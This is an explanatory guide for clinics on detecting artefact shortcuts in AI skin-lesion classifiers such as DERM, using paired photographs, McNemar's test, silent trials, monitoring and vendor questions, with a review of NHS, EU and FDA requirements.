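They also count a correct answer as an error if the classifier clearly reached it in a flawed way, because more errors are likely to follow. By this definition, the classifier fails when it detects a melanoma only because of the ink around it, even though the clinic's statistics count that detection as a success.

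### Photographing the same mole five times

The basic test uses benign lesions, which are plentiful and don't need urgent treatment. With the patient's consent, staff take five photographs of each mole:

1. plain
2. plain again, after lifting the dermatoscope off the skin and putting it back
3. with a ruler or scale bar
4. under different lighting, such as the dermatoscope's other light setting
5. with surgical ink on the skin nearby

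Ink comes last because it is hard to remove completely. Repeated pressure can redden the skin, so staff should vary the order of the second, third and fourth photographs from mole to mole. Otherwise, the clinic could mistake an effect of redness for an effect of the ruler.

The second photograph measures the ordinary variation in scores. Scores change slightly whenever the angle, focus or pressure changes, so an artefact matters only if it changes them by more than that.

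The moles should vary in colour, size and body site and come from patients with different skin tones. One mole per patient is best, because scores for moles on the same back are likely to change in similar ways. The moles don't need a biopsy, because the test compares scores for the same mole. But if a plain photograph gets an unexpectedly high score, a doctor should examine the mole again.

The clinic should compare scores as well as diagnoses. Suppose the threshold for a melanoma diagnosis is 0.5, and ink multiplies the classifier's predicted odds of melanoma by 8 for every mole.

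| Mole | Plain | Plain again | With ink |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.84 |

Ink changes the diagnosis of moles B and C but not of A. If the clinic tested only moles like A and recorded only the diagnoses, it would conclude that ink is harmless. The test should therefore include some moles with scores near the threshold.

Some products give the clinic a category instead of a score. DERM, a classifier made by the London company Skin Analytics, assigns each lesion to one of seven categories, such as melanoma, atypical nevus or benign, according to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). NICE advises the NHS on which treatments and devices to use. A clinic that sees only categories can't detect small changes in the classifier's output, so it needs to test more moles.

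The classifier may also reject a photograph, and staff should record rejections separately. HealthDay's *AAD* (2026) reports that in a study of another product, DERM+, 992 of 1,074 lesions had images that passed the software's suitability check. Rejecting an inked photograph is safer than misjudging it, but someone then has to retake it or see the patient.

### McNemar's test

Suppose the clinic tests 60 nevi and gets these results for ink:

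| | Malignant with ink | Benign with ink |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant without ink | 4 | 2 |
| Benign without ink | 12 | 42 |

The 46 moles that got the same answer both times don't show in which direction ink pushes the diagnosis. McNemar's test uses only the other 14. If ink had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely, like heads or tails. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 is then

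$$p = 2\times\frac{\binom{14}{12}+\binom{14}{13}+\binom{14}{14}}{2^{14}} = 2\times\frac{91+14+1}{16384} = 0.013$$

The factor of 2 accounts for the opposite result, in which most of the diagnoses that ink changes become benign. A p-value this low is good evidence that ink raises the scores. A clinic that tests three artefacts should use a stricter limit than the usual 0.05, because three tests of harmless artefacts would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 14% of the time. Dividing 0.05 by three gives a limit of 0.017, and the p-value here is still below it.

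McNemar's test can miss an artefact that makes the classifier erratic. If a ruler changes 10 diagnoses from benign to malignant and 10 from malignant to benign, the p-value is 1, although a third of the diagnoses changed. The repeat photographs reveal the problem. Suppose only 3 of the 60 moles received different diagnoses in the two plain photographs, and the ruler also changed the diagnosis for 2 of those 3. Then 18 moles changed diagnosis only with the ruler, and 1 only on the repeat. McNemar's test on these 19 moles gives a p-value below 0.001.

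### How many moles are enough?

If a clinic tests 30 moles and sees no changed diagnoses, the artefact could still be changing almost one diagnosis in ten. When an artefact changes a share $r$ of diagnoses, the chance of seeing no changes in $n$ moles is $(1-r)^n$. For 30 moles, this chance is still 5% when $r$ is 9.5%, so the test does not show that the artefact is safe.

The same formula gives the number of moles needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one change:

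| Share of diagnoses that the artefact changes | Moles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

A rate of 5% is worth detecting. If a clinic photographs 2,000 harmless moles a year and half of the pictures include a ruler, that rate would mean about 50 wrong answers a year.

These numbers are enough to notice a change but not to prove that the artefact caused it, because diagnoses will also occasionally change between two plain photographs. McNemar's test needs at least six changes, all in the same direction, to give a p-value below 0.05. If 5% of diagnoses changed, 59 moles would produce only about three changes. The clinic would need about 160 moles for an 80% chance of six or more, assuming no changes in the other direction. As a compromise, it could start with 60 and photograph more if any artefact changes one or two diagnoses.

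A clinic needs far fewer moles to detect a strong effect. In the earlier studies, ink and the worst scale bars changed so many diagnoses that a test on 30 moles would almost certainly have detected their effects.

### Melanomas need a separate test

If the product returns only a diagnosis, tests on benign moles mostly reveal artefacts that raise the score, because an artefact that lowers it, as the coloured patches did, leaves a benign diagnosis unchanged. If the product returns scores, the clinic may notice that an artefact lowers them for benign moles too, but its effect on melanomas could still be different.

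Melanomas are too rare for the five-photograph test, and the test is not a good reason to delay surgery. The clinic can instead use stored, artefact-free photographs of biopsy-confirmed melanomas. Staff digitally add ink, a scale bar, a dark border or a sticker without changing the lesion, then run the classifier on both versions. To test the effect of lighting, they have to shift the colours of the whole image.

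Digital editing can cause its own errors, so two controls are useful:

- Open and save each photograph in the editing software without adding anything, then score it. Saving can compress the file again and slightly change the pixels.
- Add digital ink to the plain photographs of the nevi from the first test and compare the scores with those for real ink on the same nevi. If real ink has a much larger effect, the melanoma test will probably underestimate the danger.

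The test can reveal a lost melanoma only if the classifier detected it in the plain photograph. A clinic whose classifier has a sensitivity of 90% therefore needs about 66 melanomas to include 59 detected ones. In the surgical ink study, the classifier detected 22 melanomas and lost none, which is still consistent with a true loss rate of up to 13%. Many clinics will have to pool their photographs with those of other hospitals. Public archives are a poor substitute because the developer may have trained the classifier on their images.

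If a product accepts photographs only from its own app, the clinic has to ask the vendor to run the edited images, preferably without saying which ones contain an artefact.

### A silent trial before use

A silent trial measures how accurate the classifier is on a clinic's own patients, which paired tests don't do. Staff photograph patients as they normally would and the classifier scores the images, but the patients' doctors don't see the scores. The clinic later compares the scores with the final diagnoses.

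A silent trial also tests the threshold, so a clinic can discover a drop in sensitivity before any patient depends on the result. *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022), an editorial in *The Lancet Digital Health*, describes an audit of a program for detecting hip fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that the program's sensitivity fell at the threshold chosen in advance.

British guidance suggests something similar for DERM. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging* (2025) says that dermatologists at a new site may want to review the classifier's answers for "an agreed number of interactions". NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to consider starting with this second read and to move to autonomous use once they are confident in how the system works locally. Neither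 document specifies how many cases to review. If a classifier misses 5% of melanomas, a hospital that reviews only 20 melanomas has a 36% chance of seeing no misses.

A second read is also a weaker test than a silent trial if the reviewer sees the classifier's answer first. Wrong advice misled even experts in an earlier reader study. NICE suggests that the company track over time how often reviewers disagree with DERM. A falling rate might mean that the classifier has improved, or that the reviewers have stopped checking carefully.

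Disagreement between a classifier and its reviewers is hard to interpret without a final diagnosis. NICE reports a 2023 study in which reviewers at two NHS trusts overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges that DERM proposed. DERM's sensitivity for cancer in that study was 96% to 100%, so many of the overturned cases were probably harmless lesions that cautious reviewers wanted someone to examine.

#### An example from the Mayo Clinic

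A Mayo Clinic study tested a score called DEXI on the clinic's own patients. HealthDay (2026) reports that the researchers compared the score with biopsy results for 261 lesions from 178 patients. The reported groups add up to only 239 lesions.

| Biopsy result | Lesions | Average DEXI score |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 160 | 2.5 |
| Skin cancer other than melanoma | 65 | 7.8 |
| Melanoma | 14 | 6.0 |

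With a threshold of 3.0, the sensitivity was 93.7% and the specificity was 75%, which corresponds to classifying 74 of the 79 cancers and 120 of the 160 benign lesions correctly. We can't tell from these figures how many of the five missed cancers were melanomas. If none were, the true miss rate for melanoma could still be as high as 19%, because the test included only 14 melanomas. If all five were, the sensitivity for melanoma was 64%. The researchers also seem to have chosen the threshold using the same lesions, which usually makes results look better than they will be for new patients.

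This is useful local validation, and the researchers ask for more of it. It doesn't test for shortcuts, because each lesion contributed one result under the clinic's usual conditions. All the patients had photographs taken with the same whole-body camera system, then dermoscopy. If the Mayo Clinic's doctors handle suspicious lesions in a way that shows in the images, a classifier that used this clue would have done well in the study. Rescoring the same 239 images with an added scale bar or a small shift in colour would be an easy first check.

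### Monitoring error rates

Once the classifier is in use, the clinic should record the phone, lens, site, photographer, skin tone and software version for every image, along with any ink, ruler, hair or dark corners visible in it. If this takes too long, it can label a random sample of a few hundred images instead.

The clinic can then compare false alarms and missed cancers between groups. The groups must contain similar lesions, because specificity depends heavily on which benign lesions the classifier receives. DERM+ had a specificity of 24.4% in the study HealthDay describes, where doctors had selected every lesion for biopsy. DERM reached 70% to 73% at the two NHS trusts, where GPs had referred the patients. The classifier would therefore seem worse at a site that photographs only worrying moles, even if the photographs were perfect.

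If error rates differ between images with and without rulers, the next step is a paired test.

Missed melanomas are too rare to monitor by site. If two sites have 20 melanomas each in a year and the classifier misses one at the first and three at the second, the difference could easily be due to chance. The share of lesions that the classifier calls benign is much faster to measure because it needs no diagnosis. If this share is normally 35% and a site photographs 400 lesions a month, it would vary by chance between about 30% and 40% in most months. If it falls to 25% just after the site buys new lenses, the clinic should test the lenses without waiting for biopsy results.

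Skin tone needs particular attention, and even less data is available for testing it. NICE notes that one study of DERM included no patients with black skin and that in another only 1% of patients had black skin. The company's more recent data showed no missed cancers in people with black or brown skin, but NICE considered the amount of data too small to rely on. If such data contained ten cancers, finding all ten would still be compatible with a true miss rate of 26%. NICE and NHS England therefore want a health professional to review every lesion on black or brown skin during the three-year evaluation. According to Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, this extra review typically affects about 2% to 4% of patients.

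#### Reviewing every missed melanoma

The clinic should regularly search pathology records, and ideally a cancer registry, for patients diagnosed with melanoma after the classifier called the same lesion benign.

For each missed melanoma, staff should check the original photograph for anything unusual, such as a sticker, a colour cast or a dark border. They can then remove or correct it digitally and run the classifier on the edited image. If the result changes to malignant, they should look for the same feature in other photographs. Liu and colleagues distinguish a single error from a failure mode, a tendency to fail whenever certain conditions occur. A failure mode is more urgent because other patients' photographs may have the same feature.

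A few correctly detected melanomas are worth reviewing the same way. If the classifier calls one benign once the ink is removed, it would probably have missed that melanoma in an unmarked photograph.

#### Repeating the tests after an update

DERM doesn't change while in use, but its maker can release a new version. A clinic should therefore keep the photographs from its paired tests and score them again after every update, which takes little time because the patients don't have to be photographed again. McNemar's test can also compare the two versions, using the old and new classifications of each image as the pair.

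The clinic should not share these photographs with the vendor. If the vendor used them for training, the classifier might do well on them without being any better on new patients. Vendors do want such data. NICE reports that Skin Analytics, for example, lowers its price for hospitals that share their biopsy results.

A clinic that changes its phone or lens needs to test the classifier on new photographs, because the old ones don't show how the new equipment records colour. The DERM+ results, for example, come from one model of phone with one lens attachment. Skin Analytics now also offers DERM Zero, which the company said in June is certified to assess lesions in photographs from an ordinary smartphone (Skin Analytics, 2026). Tests on dermoscopic images provide little evidence of how well a classifier works on such photographs.

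### Taking better photographs

Good photography prevents many of these errors, whether or not the clinic has tested for them. The following rules cost almost nothing:

- Photograph the lesion before anyone marks the skin.
- Keep rulers, stickers, plasters, clothing and jewellery out of the picture. If the record needs a ruler, take a second photograph and don't send it to the classifier.
- Turn off any scale bar that the camera software adds.
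- Zoom in enough to avoid dark corners, but stay within the vendor's instructions on distance and framing.
- Use the same lens, light setting and colour setting for every patient.
- Move hair aside and press out gel bubbles.
- If an artefact is unavoidable, record it and ask a doctor to judge the lesion.

Some lesions are unsuitable for the classifier however carefully staff photograph them. In studies of DERM, researchers excluded between 15.6% and 27.4% of lesions because of hair or because they were in the mouth, on a palm or sole, or near a nail. The clinic needs another way to assess these patients.

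If a paired test shows that rulers cause false alarms, banning rulers from photos may be enough. If a common kind of lighting makes the classifier miss melanomas, the clinic should require a doctor's review or stop using the classifier until the vendor has fixed the problem. In the University of Birmingham's *AI in health*, Liu says that health staff can use an audit to make a system safer or withdraw it completely. British clinics should also report harm to patients to the national regulator through its Yellow Card scheme.

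### Questions for the vendor

The vendor can answer some questions that a clinic can't investigate on its own:

- Where did the training photographs come from, and did the melanomas and benign lesions come from the same clinics?
- How often did ink, rulers, stickers and dark corners appear with each diagnosis?
- Has anyone run paired tests for these artefacts, on how many nevi and how many melanomas?
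- Which phones, lenses and light settings did the accuracy studies use?
- How many melanomas on dark skin did those studies include, and how many did the classifier miss?
- Can the clinic see the scores, and can it upload stored photographs for testing?
- What does the software do with a photograph that contains ink or a ruler?
- Will the vendor announce every update in advance and let the clinic keep the old version while it tests the new one?
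- Who looks for cancers among patients whom the classifier has cleared?

In 2022, an ISIC working group published the CLEAR Derm guidelines, a checklist for studies of image-based AI in dermatology. It lists much of the same information for developers to report, including image artefacts, how the photographs were taken, and skin tone. A vendor who has followed it should have many of the answers ready.

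The number of melanomas in a paired test is far more informative than an answer such as "our network was trained on diverse data." That answer is not enough, because even Moleanalyzer-pro, which had a very large training set, failed with some scale bars.

### When no doctor looks at the photograph

These tests matter most when a classifier's benign result is final. In October, HealthDay (2026) reported on an autonomous pathway at two hospital sites. The software checked that each picture was a dermoscopic image of sufficient quality, then classified the lesion. The hospitals could discharge patients with benign results without a clinician's review, while a dermatologist assessed high-risk cases remotely. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Autonomer KI-Agent könnte Kapazitäten für Tausende dermatologischer Termine schaffen* (2026) describes a British system that works this way and gives patients safety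 advice before sending them home.

HealthDay doesn't name the product, but it was probably DERM, because Skin Analytics says DERM is the only AI with the highest class of European device certificate for autonomous use.

| | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier proposed discharge | 37% | 32% |
| Autonomous discharge after exclusions | 31% | 25% |
| Further discharges by remote dermatologists | 24% | 25% |

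The pathway handled 8,391 patients, and 86% agreed to an autonomous decision. If the percentages apply to all of these patients, about 2,100 to 2,600 went home without a clinician looking at their photographs. The biopsy rate was 26% to 29%, compared with 43% for ordinary appointments. The researchers estimated that the pathway saved 2,851 hours of clinicians' time.

These benefits matter for a service with long waiting lists. The evidence on safety is harder to judge, because HealthDay reports that false negatives were rare and that the researchers found no adverse outcomes within the available follow-up, but doesn't give the number of missed cancers or the length of follow-up. Short follow-up would make almost any classifier look safe, since a patient with an early melanoma may feel well for months or years after discharge and may go to a different hospital when it grows.

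Stanciuc (2026) reports in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* that DERM will go live in all 18 NHS trusts in the South East from autumn 2026, covering another 9 million people. The company's own monitoring data suggest that DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers, and that 99.5% of the patients it clears have no skin cancer.

The second figure makes a classifier look better than it is, because cancer is uncommon in this group. According to NICE, 6% of urgent referrals have a confirmed skin cancer, so a rule that discharged everybody would be right 94% of the time. The figure also barely changes when a classifier gets much worse. Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 lesions, including 600 cancers, and correctly clears 3,300 benign ones. With a sensitivity of 98%, it misses 12 cancers, and 99.6% of its benign answers are right. If a shortcut lowers its sensitivity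 to 90%, it misses 60 cancers, but 98.2% of its benign answers are still right.

The sensitivity figures depend on follow-up too. NICE examined earlier company data on 85,955 lesions, which gave a sensitivity of 97% for all skin cancers and 95% for melanoma. Only 27,747 of these lesions had been assessed in hospital with a recent version of DERM and had a final outcome that could be used in the calculation. A cancer in a patient who never returned to the service may be missing from these data.

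None of this is evidence that DERM relies on a shortcut. Dermatologists miss cancers too, and a 2024 evaluation for the NHS that Stanciuc cites found DERM slightly better than face-to-face assessment at ruling out melanoma, with 99.8% of its answers correct compared with 98.9% for face-to-face assessment. But a dermatologist will ignore a sticker next to a dark, irregular lesion, and an autonomous pathway has no dermatologist to do so.

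In a study of more than 2,300 patients, members of the public and GPs, avoiding missed cancers was the most important factor in AI skin cancer checks for every group, according to the University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026). Participants also preferred tools for health professionals over tools for patients to use at home.

### What regulators require

In England, NICE allows hospitals to use DERM for three years while the company that makes it collects more evidence. A review in March 2026 left NICE's recommendations unchanged. The company must show how DERM affects the work of dermatology services and how accurate it is on black or brown skin. NICE also wants data on patients' age, sex and ethnicity, on disagreements between DERM and current practice, and on the software version. It can withdraw its guidance if the company doesn't provide this evidence.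 NICE's list of data to collect doesn't include artefacts or paired tests.

EU law requires manufacturers to keep collecting data on a medical device after they start selling it. For high-risk AI systems, which include most diagnostic software, the AI Act will also require developers to examine their data for biases that could affect people's health or lead to discrimination, and to monitor the system in use. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). The later date should apply to medical devices, because it was intended for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

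In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA can also approve planned software changes in advance. In nonbinding draft guidance from January 2025, it advised developers to report accuracy for different groups of patients and to plan how they would monitor a device after sale.

A developer could satisfy rules of this kind by comparing accuracy between men and women, or between light and dark skin, without testing whether a ruler in the image changes the prediction. For now, a clinic that wants to know this will probably have to run the test itself or make the vendor's results a condition of the contract.

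### Cues that nobody thought to vary

A paired test can't find a cue that nobody thought to vary. A classifier could pass every test for ink, rulers and lighting and still depend on the way one brand of phone sharpens edges. The sharpening would be the same in every photograph the clinic took, so comparing them wouldn't reveal its effect.

One partial remedy is to change many things at once. Staff can photograph 60 moles in their own clinic and again on the same day in another hospital, with that hospital's phone, lens, lamp and photographer. If the scores differ much more than they do between two plain photographs of the same mole, something in the second setting is affecting them. To find out what, the clinic can then swap the phone, the lens and the lamp one at a time. If the scores agree, the result covers only the equipment at those two sites.

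Some cues can't be varied. Nobody can photograph the same mole on a younger patient or on a different part of the body, and editing the picture to imitate this would change many other things. For these cues, a clinic has to compare different patients, even though such comparisons are ambiguous.

The silent trial and the review of missed melanomas can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected, but only after it has caused errors. If the clinic's habits match those in the training data, a shortcut may cause no errors until those habits change.
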